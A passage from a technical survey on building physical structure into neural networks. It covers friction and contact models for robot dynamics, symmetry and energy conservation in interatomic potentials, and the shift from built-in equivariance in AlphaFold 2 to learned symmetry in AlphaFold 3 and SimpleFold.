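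Trinh and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian networks without a friction model do considerably worse than an ordinary network. Their figures support this on the first three joints for the network that learns the Lagrangian as a single function. But DeLaN equalled or beat the ordinary network on all six joints, and lost mainly to the network with memory. The test data came from the same kind of motion as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would behave at new speeds.

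If the geometry is known, engineers can also keep the whole equation of motion and fit only its parameters. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study of a KUKA robot arm in which such a model, with a simple friction formula, was significantly more accurate than ordinary and Lagrangian networks.

### Adding friction without losing the physics

A designer can add friction to a Lagrangian network as a formula with a few coefficients. Common choices include viscous friction, which is proportional to speed, and Coulomb friction, which has a constant size and opposes the motion. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* lists several recent designs like this for real robots, including one from 2026 that also models backlash, the slack between gears. These formulas keep their physical meaning but may not match the friction in a particular machine.

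A free network can fit any friction, but it can also learn torque that the physical part should model. In the pendulum example, it could learn the full 4.9 N·m that holds the weight up and leave the potential energy flat. The total torque would still be right, but the learned energy would be useless for control. Lutter and Peters recommend penalising the size of the free network's output during training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

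Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, excluded it by construction. They set the friction torque to

Q = −D(q, q̇)·q̇

and built the matrix D from a triangular matrix, as DeLaN builds M. Friction then changes the arm's energy at the rate −q̇ᵀ·D·q̇, which is negative whenever the arm moves, so the term can only remove energy. It is also zero when the arm is at rest. It can't take over the job of gravity, which acts on a motionless arm too. Seabourne and Cicirello proved that this form covers every force with these two properties. It doesn't cover friction that depends on the past, such as the static friction that holds a joint in place until the motor pushes hard enough.

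The model was tested on a real double pendulum and a real six-joint industrial robot. It predicted better than earlier Lagrangian designs and was competitive with an ordinary neural model. Its structure also improved predictions for unseen states, most clearly when training data were limited.

Results from Gruver and colleagues suggest trying a simpler model first. On simulated pendulums with drag, a Hamiltonian network without a friction term fitted the data poorly, while one with an added learned term did well. A neural ODE with only the link between position and velocity built in did equally well, using a fraction of the weights and computation. However, it doesn't provide an energy function, so it can't replace a Hamiltonian network when the controller needs one.

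### Contact and robots that walk

Contact is harder to model than joint friction because the force starts abruptly and depends on where the two bodies touch. Lutter and Peters surveyed the field and found only two designs that handled contact. One covered elastic collisions of simple shapes such as balls. The other used a physics simulator with the shapes and joints of all the bodies built in. An engineer who has that information can write down the equation of motion and fit its parameters directly.

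On simulated walking and hopping robots, Gruver and colleagues found that Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs in every case and had trouble fitting even the training data. The neural ODE with the position rule did best. These robots gain energy from their motors and lose it at every footfall, which makes their motion harder to fit with a network built around a conserved quantity.

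Some newer designs extend the Lagrangian approach to robots that are not fixed to the floor. *Floating-Base Deep Lagrangian Networks* (2025) uses simulated and real data to compare one such design with an ordinary network, DeLaN and models based on Newton's equations. The design's mass matrix has zeros wherever two limbs affect each other only through the body, a pattern that follows from how the limbs branch. Tests of Lagrangian networks still rarely use robots without a fixed base, and most use machines with few joints.

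## Forces between atoms: rotation symmetry and energy conservation

Energy conservation and rotation symmetry both hold exactly for an isolated group of atoms, whereas friction and contact make energy conservation a poor assumption for many robots. Chemists long built both properties into their networks, but several recent models leave out one or the other and rely on very large training sets instead. Their results show how much building in exact physical knowledge helps when data are plentiful.

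### Learning an energy from quantum mechanics

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the positions and chemical elements of a group of atoms and returns their potential energy V. The force on atom j, at position rⱼ, is

fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ

so it points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. A molecular dynamics simulation uses the forces to move every atom a short way, computes the forces again, and repeats this many thousands of times. A relaxation follows the forces downhill until they vanish, which gives a stable structure.

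Researchers usually get accurate energies and forces from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Its running time typically grows with the cube of the system's size, so ten times as many atoms take a thousand times as long (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*). Researchers therefore run it on small systems, train a network on the results, and use the network to predict forces in larger or longer simulations.

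Nearly all of these networks are graph neural networks, with an edge between any two atoms closer than a few ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre). They build in symmetry under shifts and relabelling of the atoms, but researchers disagree about whether to build in rotation symmetry and energy conservation as well.

### Layers that carry vectors and tensors

A network that uses only the distances between atoms is automatically rotation invariant, but it loses information. Suppose an atom at the origin has two neighbours at distance 1. The molecule is straight if they are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and bent if they are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The central atom receives the same two distances either way, so one round of message passing can't distinguish the two shapes.

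An equivariant layer lets each atom store vectors too. Adding up the arrows from the central atom to its neighbours gives (0, 0) for the straight molecule and (1, 1) for the bent one. The squared lengths of these sums, 0 and 2, don't change under rotation, so the network can use them to compute the energy.

Summing vectors can't distinguish every arrangement of neighbours. Four neighbours may form a flat square or a tetrahedron around an atom, and in both cases the arrows to them cancel. The network can instead multiply the components of each arrow with one another and add up the resulting 3×3 tables. For arrows of length 1, the diagonal of the sum is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3) for the tetrahedron and (2, 2, 0) for the square, where the last entry is zero because the square is flat.

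A tensor of order ℓ consists of 2ℓ + 1 numbers that mix with one another when the molecule turns. A single invariant number has order 0 and a vector has order 1. The table above has order 2 once the average of its diagonal entries is subtracted from each of them. Some shapes need higher orders. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, point out that the arrangement of six neighbours in a regular octahedron shows up only in tensors of order 4 or higher.

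The layer computes a message by multiplying the sender's stored features by tensors that encode the direction between the two atoms. Fixed numbers called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients specify which combinations of components rotate correctly. For example, two vectors can form a dot product (order 0), a cross product (order 1) or a tensor of order 2. Training sets the weight of each product, but each weight multiplies a whole vector or tensor rather than a single component.

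Applying an ordinary activation function such as max(0, z) to each component of a vector would break the rotation symmetry. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter-turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which the function leaves unchanged. Equivariant layers therefore apply such functions only to numbers that rotation does not change, and use the outputs to scale whole vectors and tensors.

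In a straightforward implementation, the computation needed for the products grows with the sixth power of the maximum order, so raising that maximum from 2 to 4 can multiply the computation by 64.

NequIP, which Simon Batzner and colleagues published in 2022, pioneered equivariant graph networks of this kind for interatomic potentials. It outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times fewer training examples, but the models differed in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not account for all of the saving. Needing fewer examples mattered a great deal when a typical data set covered one substance. It is less urgent now that data sets contain more than 100 million structures from across the periodic table.

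### Four kinds of network on 34 million molecules

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Khang Ngo and Siamak Ravanbakhsh measured how the benefit changes with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. The unconstrained network received the raw displacement between each pair of atoms. EGNN stores vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN stores tensors, here up to order 4. The table gives the scaling exponents for the test error.

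| Network | Data | Parameters | Operations | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Using ten times as many operations reduced the error by a factor of 1.4 for the unconstrained network and 2.5 for eSEN. This comparison already includes the extra operations that tensor products require. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh counted about 74 operations per weight per atom in eSEN and 2.3 in the unconstrained network. Equivariant networks also use graphics processors less efficiently, so the last column measures time. On the fitted curves, the error after ten GPU-hours of training is 0.46 for the unconstrained network and 0.13 for eSEN.

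Building in symmetry did not detectably change the exponent for falling rigid objects. Here the exponents differ clearly, so if the trends continued, an unconstrained network would fall further behind one with built-in symmetry as both were scaled up.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network rotation symmetry by adding a loss term for its error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The data exponent rose slightly and the parameter exponent fell, leaving the compute exponent unchanged. Reaching a given error took about six times as many operations because the network had to process six versions of every molecule.

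Elhag and colleagues had more success with a different loss term. Their model, TransIP, is an ordinary transformer with a small extra network that takes a rotation and the transformer's internal representation of a molecule, and predicts the representation of the rotated molecule. The loss penalises the difference between the predicted and actual representations, so it acts on the internal representation and not only on the final answer. After five passes through a million molecules, the force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer trained on rotated copies (1 meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). With four million molecules, the two had similar energy errors, but TransIP still predicted forces better. Elhag and colleagues didn't fit a compute exponent, so their result doesn't contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's, but it does show that one unsuccessful symmetry loss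 is weak evidence against symmetry losses in general.

### Which symmetries a network can learn

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need in order to learn each symmetry. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 Å.

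- **Rotations.** An influential neighbour may be about 4 Å away, somewhere on a sphere with an area of 4π·4² ≈ 200 Å². Covering the sphere with patches of 0.1 × 0.1 Å takes about 20,000 copies.
- **Relabelling.** Thirty neighbours have 30! ≈ 3 × 10³² possible orders.
- **Shifts.** A repeating crystal cell 10 Å wide needs (10/0.1)³, or a million, copies. A molecule in open space would need infinitely many.
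- **Mirror inversion.** Two copies are enough.

The figure for rotations counts only the directions in which one neighbour can lie. The other neighbours can also turn around that direction, which would multiply the number by about 250. Large data sets partly compensate for missing rotation symmetry because they contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. But no data set could supply 30! relabelled copies, which is why designers who drop rotation symmetry almost always keep permutation symmetry.

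### An unconstrained model with 730 million parameters

Bigi and colleagues then trained a large network without built-in rotation symmetry. Its architecture, PET, applies a transformer to the edges around each atom, so each edge can use information from all the others. The largest version has 730 million parameters. They trained it on three collections of materials, with randomly rotated and mirrored copies, and made more passes through the data than were used for published equivariant models.

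The main test was Matbench Discovery, in which a model relaxes about 257,000 hypothetical crystals and predicts which are stable. The F1 score is high only if the model finds most of the stable crystals and selects few unstable ones. The benchmark also measures errors in the atoms' relaxed positions and in thermal conductivity, which depends on how the crystal vibrates.

| Model | Rotation symmetry | F1 | Conductivity error | Position error |
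|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET | learned | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.060 Å |
| eSEN | built in | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.061 Å |
| NequIP | built in | 0.906 | 0.125 | 0.063 Å |

On the SPICE collection of molecules, a PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test groups and lower force errors on five. eSEN had lower force errors on the other two, water (2.50 against 3.05 meV/Å) and amino acids in solution (3.68 against 4.37). PET trained for three times as many passes over the data as eSEN, though Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' running speeds that both used about the same total computation.

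On SPICE, a small PET with 14 million parameters had higher force errors than the small eSEN on six of the seven groups. The unconstrained PET overtook the equivariant eSEN only in the larger versions, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's parameter exponents suggest it should fall further behind as models grow.

### Why the two studies disagree

One likely reason is the choice of unconstrained baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a plain message-passing network because ordinary transformers were unstable in their early trials. Adding layers made this network worse, while the equivariant networks improved with depth up to 12 to 16 layers. PET is a much more developed design that applies a transformer to the neighbourhood of each atom. The exponent of 0.14 therefore describes one simple unconstrained network, and Bigi and colleagues didn't fit an exponent for theirs.

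The four networks also differ in ways other than symmetry. eSEN is exactly equivariant whether its tensors stop at order 2 or order 4, but its compute exponent is 0.35 at order 2 and 0.40 at order 4. GemNet-OC and EGNN both respect the symmetry exactly, but GemNet-OC scales better, perhaps because it considers four atoms at a time. The unconstrained network and EGNN are the most alike, since both pass messages between pairs of atoms. The data exponent rises only from 0.31 for the unconstrained network to 0.39 for EGNN.

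Theory also suggests that symmetry alone can't explain an increase to 0.75. In the kernel theorem, rotations raise the exponent only by removing three input dimensions. The molecules in this data set have an average of 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates. For a target with smoothness s = 6, removing three dimensions would raise the predicted exponent only from 0.129 to 0.133. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point without the numbers and call for a theory that explains their result.

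*MatRIS* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the ability to represent angles matters. Its network is rotation invariant but takes the angles between neighbouring bonds as input instead of using high-order tensors. Among models trained only on a standard set of 1.6 million structures, it reached an F1 score of 0.847, compared with 0.831 for eSEN. A smaller version roughly matched eSEN with less than a sixth of the training time. This shows that much of the benefit credited to high-order tensors can be achieved without them and with less computation. It doesn't show that symmetry is dispensable, because the network's invariance is still exact.

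Training length explains less. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main runs made a single pass through the data, which could put a network that must learn the symmetry at a disadvantage. But when they also trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, the unconstrained network with rotated copies kept its exponent of about 0.14, and eSEN's lead continued to grow. Longer training helps PET, but it didn't close the gap for this simpler network.

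The near-tie in F1 may hide differences between models, because it could reflect a limit of the data that affects all of them. Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, found that enlarging the training set from 10.5 to 113 million structures improved energy predictions for new crystals much less than expected. The largest errors were in compounds of metals such as vanadium and iron, for which the training data are inconsistent. Their thermal-conductivity error kept falling steadily with more data, so the thermal-conductivity column in the table is more informative than the F1 column. PET has the lowest thermal-conductivity error.

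Kavanagh and colleagues also weakened the objection that equivariant models need too much compute. Faster code for the tensor products and other changes made training 5 to 10 times faster, so a model could train on more than 100 million structures in 100 to 750 GPU-hours. Their largest NequIP model, with 32 million parameters, matches the 730-million-parameter PET in relaxed positions (0.060 Å) and comes close in thermal conductivity (0.129 against PET's 0.119). Parameter counts are a poor measure of compute, however, because an equivariant network performs many more operations with each weight.

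Together, the studies support a narrower claim than either title suggests. A simple unconstrained network scales badly on this task, but a carefully designed one can equal the best equivariant networks at the sizes developers now train. Neither study trained PET and eSEN on the same data with a measured, equal budget, so it is unknown which would do better at ten or a hundred times the scale. The developers of PET and NequIP also tested their own models, which is a reason to treat small differences with caution.

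### Averaging over rotations

For their results on materials, Bigi and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over a grid of rotations at test time. This reduced the position error from 0.070 to 0.060 Å and raised the share of crystals classified correctly from 97.5% to 97.7%, but the conductivity error didn't change. In molecular dynamics, it takes less computation to rotate the structure at random before each step, so that errors tied to orientation tend to cancel over time.

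A small asymmetry in a model's forces can change a result qualitatively, as it did for titanium. Titanium's body-centred cubic crystal form occurs at high temperature but is unstable in a static calculation, meaning that small displacements of the atoms can grow. Symmetry makes the forces in this form exactly zero, so an equivariant model leaves the atoms where they are. PET's slight asymmetry displaced them, and the crystal relaxed into a different structure. Averaging over rotations delayed this but didn't prevent it. A user who wants to keep the original form can remove the force components that break the crystal's symmetry.

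Learned symmetry has also been adequate for quantities harder to represent than energies. Abbott and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Bigi, trained PET to predict molecules' charge distributions, their response to magnetic fields and their electron densities. Larger networks broke the symmetry less, and averaging the predictions of N separately trained networks reduced the violation by a factor of about √N.

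Abbott and colleagues also found a case in which an equivariant network fails because designers limit the order of its tensors to save computation. The task was to predict a table of numbers describing the electrons in slightly distorted gold crystals, with components up to order 6. They fitted each network to one structure and tested it on 99 others. MACE, an equivariant network, did well on components no higher than the maximum order of its tensors. It could build some higher ones by multiplying its tensors together, but on new structures these predictions were often no better than predicting zero. PET networks with as many weights generalised at every order, except for the smallest version, which needed a modified output layer. As in Ashworth and colleagues' two-unit example, the architecture had the correct symmetry but excluded part of the answer.

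Averaging a network's predictions over rotations doesn't help if the network has learned the wrong thing. For one fluorine compound, the agreement between PET's predicted spectrum and the reference varied from 0.80 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) depending on the molecule's orientation. The average over all orientations was no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues conclude that such a spread mostly indicates chemistry that is rare in the training data.

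### Forces that don't come from an energy

Energy conservation is a separate choice from rotation symmetry. PET's final version doesn't enforce rotation symmetry, but it computes forces as derivatives of its predicted energy. Such forces are called conservative, because the work they do around any closed path is zero. Hamiltonian networks also use derivatives of a predicted energy to model mechanical systems.

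The alternative is to predict the forces directly as a second output. This makes predictions two to three times faster because it avoids the backward pass needed to compute the derivatives. Directly predicted forces sometimes also score better on benchmarks. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, suggests that this is because the network can fit energies and forces independently.

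A small error in direct forces can add up. Suppose a spring pulls an atom of mass 1 towards the origin with a force of (−x, −y), but the network predicts

f = (−x − 0.01·y, −y + 0.01·x)

The error is 1% of the force and always points anticlockwise around the origin. If the atom moves anticlockwise on a circle of radius 1, the error always pushes it forward and adds 0.01·2π ≈ 0.063 units of energy per lap. The atom starts with a total energy of 1, so it gains 6% on the first lap and keeps gaining after that. An equally large error in a conservative force could change the shape of the path, but it couldn't add energy on every lap.

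The derivatives of the forces reveal the problem. If a force comes from an energy, the change in fₓ as y increases must equal the change in f_y as x increases, since both are the same second derivative of V. Here they are −0.01 and +0.01. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, use this to measure how far a model is from being conservative. They collect all the derivatives in a matrix J and compute

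λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for conservative forces and about 0.01 in the example. For liquid water, it was 0.004 for a PET network trained on water to predict forces directly, and 0.015 for ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model.

A network can't easily learn energy conservation from transformed copies of its data, because the property doesn't correspond to any rotation or shift of the atoms. Adding λ to the loss would require computing the full matrix J, which has 90 × 90 derivatives for 30 atoms and would make training too slow in practice.

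### Runaway heating in simulated water

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti used these models to simulate water that exchanged no energy with its surroundings. With conservative forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. It rose by about 7,000 billion degrees per second with PET's direct forces, and about ten times faster with ORB's. At PET's rate, water at 27 °C reaches its boiling point after about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Simulations often have to cover a nanosecond, a hundred times as long. ORB had not trained on this water data set, so its result isn't a fair measure of its best performance.

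Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. It can remove the extra heat, but a strong setting may be needed. A thermostat that acts on each atom separately left the water 12.8 degrees too hot at a weak setting and 0.1 degrees too hot at a strong one, but the strong setting slowed the movement of molecules through the liquid about fivefold. The simulation then has to run longer to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the gain in speed.

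A gentler thermostat that adjusts all velocities together kept the average temperature within 0.3 degrees of the target, but the oxygen atoms were 9.9 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4.4 degrees too cold. With ORB, the oxygen was 70 degrees too cold and the hydrogen 36 degrees too hot. In real water at equilibrium, both have the same temperature.

Direct forces were also less accurate in this study, with a force error of 24.8 meV/Å compared with 19.4 meV/Å for conservative forces. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti attribute this partly to conservative forces reflecting a wider region around each atom. A conservative force on an atom depends on the predicted energies of all its neighbours, and each of those energies depends on that neighbour's own surroundings.

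### Relaxation and vibrations

Direct forces also cause problems in relaxation, where atoms are moved until the forces on them vanish. Forces that don't come from an energy can drive the atoms around a loop indefinitely. In tests on water, an inaccurate direct-force model failed completely. The more accurate PET and ORB reached reasonable structures, but with some relaxation algorithms the remaining forces fluctuated so much that it was hard to decide when to stop.

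The 2026 PET model can produce both conservative and direct forces, so the two can be compared within a single network. When Bigi and colleagues relaxed the Matbench Discovery crystals, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å with conservative forces, but only 16% did with direct forces. Averaging over rotations raised the direct-force figure to 77%, so in this case broken rotation symmetry caused most of the loss, rather than the lack of an energy.

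Averaging helped less with vibrations. A crystal's natural vibrations, called phonons, depend on how the forces change when atoms move slightly, so small inconsistencies matter more. With rotation averaging, the error in thermal conductivity was 0.119 for conservative forces and 0.197 for direct ones. In a separate test with an earlier version, the error in the shear modulus, a measure of resistance to twisting, rose from 8.7 to 23.0 gigapascals.

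Ordinary force errors did not reveal this problem. On one set of crystals that overlaps with the training data, the earlier version had a force error of 12.5 meV/Å with direct forces and 21.3 meV/Å with conservative ones. Choosing by this score would have favoured direct forces, which were much worse for predicting stiffness.

### Combining direct and conservative forces

Direct forces can still save computation. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti recommend first training a network on direct forces, which is faster, and then fine-tuning its energy output so that the derivatives match the true forces. This reached the accuracy of a fully conservative model in much less training time. The 730-million-parameter PET was trained the same way, with ten passes through its largest data set on direct forces, five more on conservative forces, and a final pass on smaller data sets.

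A simulation can also use both, moving the atoms with direct forces and applying a correction from the conservative forces every M steps. If a conservative step takes F times as long as a direct one, the average step takes 1 + (F − 1)/M times as long as a direct one, or 1.125 times with F = 2 and M = 8. The measured slowdown was about 20%. The combined simulation avoided the runaway heating, and its results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

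*Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) takes this further by training a separate, simpler network to imitate the conservative one and supply the forces for most steps. The simpler network doesn't conserve energy, but it builds in rotation symmetry and the rule that internal forces cancel, which helps it match the conservative one closely. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) presents a way to speed up simulations while conserving energy throughout.

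Some systems have no energy function, so building one into the network would impose a false constraint. *Machine learning nonequilibrium phase transitions in charge-density wave insulators* (2026) describes materials that an outside influence keeps out of equilibrium. The forces on their atoms are not the derivatives of any single energy, so the network has to learn them directly.

### Accurate forces and wrong simulations

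Even a conservative, symmetric potential with a tiny average error can produce a wrong simulation. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved this for a model of a crystal in which every atom sits in its own spring-like well. They constructed a smooth learned energy that is almost perfect wherever the real crystal is likely to be, but has a false valley in a region the crystal almost never reaches. The training data contain practically nothing from that region, so the average error is tiny. A simulation that starts in the valley stays there for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. The result also holds if the learned energy fits every training example exactly and the simulation starts from one of them.

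A second construction makes the simulation's long-run behaviour wrong from any starting point. Unlikely arrangements of atoms occupy an enormous volume. A hundred atoms have 300 coordinates, so doubling the radius of a region multiplies its volume by 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Real atoms are hardly ever in these unlikely arrangements because the arrangements have high energy. If the learned energy is too low for them, the simulated atoms spend nearly all their time there because the volume is so large. Under additional assumptions, Ananth and Yue show that this can happen even if the potential is rotation invariant and gives each atom an energy that depends only on its surroundings.

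These are worst cases that the researchers designed to fail, and they don't imply that any existing model behaves this way. The proofs show that the second failure can't happen if the learned energy never falls more than a small fixed amount below the true energy for any arrangement of the atoms. Neither rotation symmetry nor energy conservation guarantees this condition, and a test set drawn from likely arrangements can't show whether it holds.

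## Protein structures: what happened when AlphaFold dropped its built-in symmetry

PET, the unconstrained model of atomic forces, learned rotation symmetry from rotated copies of its training data. AlphaFold, the best-known program for predicting protein structures, adopted the same approach in its third version. AlphaFold 2 had a final stage with built-in rotation symmetry, which AlphaFold 3 replaced with an unconstrained network trained on randomly rotated examples.

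### From a sequence to a table of pairs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of residues is quick, but measuring the folded shape can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen from the sequence. At the time, biologists knew the structures of about 100,000 proteins and the sequences of billions.

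The network also receives an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins, one per row. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, the residues there probably touch. The first and larger part of the network, the trunk, has 48 blocks that turn the alignment into a table with an entry for every pair of residues.

The trunk has some geometry built into it. If residues A and B are both within 5 Å of residue C, they can't be more than 10 Å from each other. The network therefore updates its entry for the pair A and B using the entries for A and C and for C and B, and does the same with every other residue in place of C. These triangle updates make consistent distances easier to learn but don't enforce them, so they are an inductive bias rather than a hard constraint.

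### A frame for every residue

The second part of AlphaFold 2, the structure module, turns the table into coordinates. It treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid body with its own position and orientation, called a frame. All the frames start at the same point, and eight rounds of updates move and turn them into place.

In each round, every residue receives a weighted sum of information from the others. The network places a few "query" points q and "key" points k around each residue, in that residue's own frame. If Tᵢ converts positions in the frame of residue i into shared coordinates, the weight that residue i gives to residue j depends partly on

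−c·Σₚ ‖Tᵢ(qᵢₚ) − Tⱼ(kⱼₚ)‖²

where c is positive and p runs over the points. Residues whose points lie far apart therefore exchange less information. Moving or rotating the whole protein leaves these distances unchanged.

Jumper and colleagues named this invariant point attention. The structure module also computes each frame's movement relative to that frame, so the whole module is equivariant whatever its weights. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020 on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

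### Removing the geometric attention

Jumper and colleagues also tested the network with parts removed. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who reviewed the work before publication, called one result "shocking" in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). Without invariant point attention, the network computed all the coordinates directly from one list of numbers per residue, and its accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy dropped considerably only when the developers also removed recycling, which feeds the predicted structure back through the whole network up to three more times.

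Geometric attention and recycling seem to do some of the same work. AlQuraishi considers geometric attention more efficient, because its eight small layers can replace several passes through a 48-block trunk. On his reading of the results, removing recycling alone also made little difference, although Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes "markedly" to accuracy. Removing both substantially reduced accuracy for proteins with few known relatives, which fits the theory that built-in structure matters most when other information is scarce.

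There is also reason to expect removing the symmetry to have a small effect here. AlphaFold 2's main input is a sequence, which has no orientation to rotate. The loss ignores orientation too, since it compares predicted and true atom positions after aligning the two structures on each residue's frame in turn. A network without the symmetry can therefore output a structure in any orientation without penalty. By contrast, a model of atomic forces takes atom positions as input, and these can be in any orientation.

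The table of pairs may matter more. *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, cites ablations of ESMFold, a related program that uses a protein language model instead of the alignment. Removing pair processing hurt ESMFold's performance more than replacing its structure module with a trivial one.

### Raw coordinates and random rotations

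AlphaFold 3 had to handle DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules as well as proteins. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain that frames and side-chain angles designed for amino acids become complicated when applied to molecules in general. They had also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only modestly.

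AlphaFold 3 replaced the structure module with a diffusion model that works on raw atom coordinates. During training, the network learns to recover the true positions of atoms after random noise has been added to them. To predict a new structure, it starts from pure noise, which it removes step by step. The training structures are randomly rotated and shifted to take the place of built-in equivariance.

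Diffusion also removed the need for the carefully tuned penalties that had kept AlphaFold 2 from predicting impossible bonds. If an atom is equally likely to be at +1 or −1, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts 0, where the atom never is. A diffusion model samples one of the possible positions, so it can produce realistic bond lengths even when the location of a group of atoms is uncertain.

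In *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, Chaitanya Joshi argues that diffusion models can do without exact symmetry more easily than models that predict forces. If a rotated copy of the same noise leads to a different structure, that does no harm as long as both structures are plausible. Ordinary transformers also run faster on current hardware, so they can train for longer on the same budget. Erik Bekkers of the University of Amsterdam objected that in his group's experiments equivariant diffusion models scaled better than unconstrained ones with the same number of parameters. Joshi replied that it would be more practical to compare models by computation or training time.

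AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the last version of AlphaFold 2 on both single proteins and protein complexes. Its largest advance was in placing ligands, the small molecules, including most drugs, that bind to proteins. On the PoseBusters benchmark, it placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 Å of their true position, and 93.2% when also given the location of the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026). AutoDock Vina, a standard physics-based program, reaches about 60% when given the pocket. AlphaFold 3 therefore didn't need built-in rotation symmetry to beat its predecessor. This comparison can't show whether dropping the symmetry helped, because the trunk and the training data changed at the same time.

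AlphaFold 3 keeps much of the older design. It still has 48 blocks that process the table of pairs in largely the same way, although it now uses only four, simpler blocks to process the alignment. It lacks the built-in symmetry only in the last stage, which receives a detailed description of which parts of the molecule belong near each other.

### Wrong-handed molecules and overlapping chains

Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images, and often only one fits a given protein. On the PoseBusters benchmark, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong chirality, even though the model receives a correct reference structure for each molecule and Abramson and colleagues penalised wrong-handed candidates when choosing the final answer. AlphaFold 2 didn't predict ligands, so there is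 no earlier rate to compare this with.

AlphaFold 3 also sometimes puts atoms on top of one another. In extreme cases, whole copies of a protein chain overlap. Penalising overlaps when choosing the final prediction made them rarer, and almost all the remaining ones occurred in very large complexes of protein with DNA or RNA.

Diffusion caused a third kind of error. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the model tended to generate compact, plausible-looking structures for them. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this error by adding structures predicted by an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. In those structures, such stretches appear as long, loose loops.

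AlphaFold 3 also has trouble with proteins that change shape. Cereblon, for example, is open on its own and closes when it binds certain ligands, but the model predicted the closed form in both cases.

### SimpleFold and the open successors

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed much more. This model from Apple consists of standard transformer blocks, with no alignment, table of pairs, triangle updates or equivariant layers. It takes its description of the sequence from the same family of language models that ESMFold uses, and it learns rotation symmetry from randomly rotated structures. The table gives its average TM-score on two sets of proteins, of which CASP14 is the harder. A TM-score of 1 means the overall shape is perfect.

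| Model | Information about the sequence | Table of pairs | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | alignment | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | language model | yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | language model | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | language model | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold because neither model uses sequence alignments. The larger SimpleFold model does slightly worse than ESMFold on one test set and slightly better on the other. AlphaFold 2's big lead on CASP14 may come more from its alignments than from its built-in geometry.

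SimpleFold trained on only about 160,000 experimental structures, and its largest version also trained on more than 8 million structures predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Both of those programs have geometric knowledge built in, and SimpleFold could have learned some of it from their predictions. Its scores therefore don't show that a plain transformer could have learned to predict protein structures from the experimental data alone.

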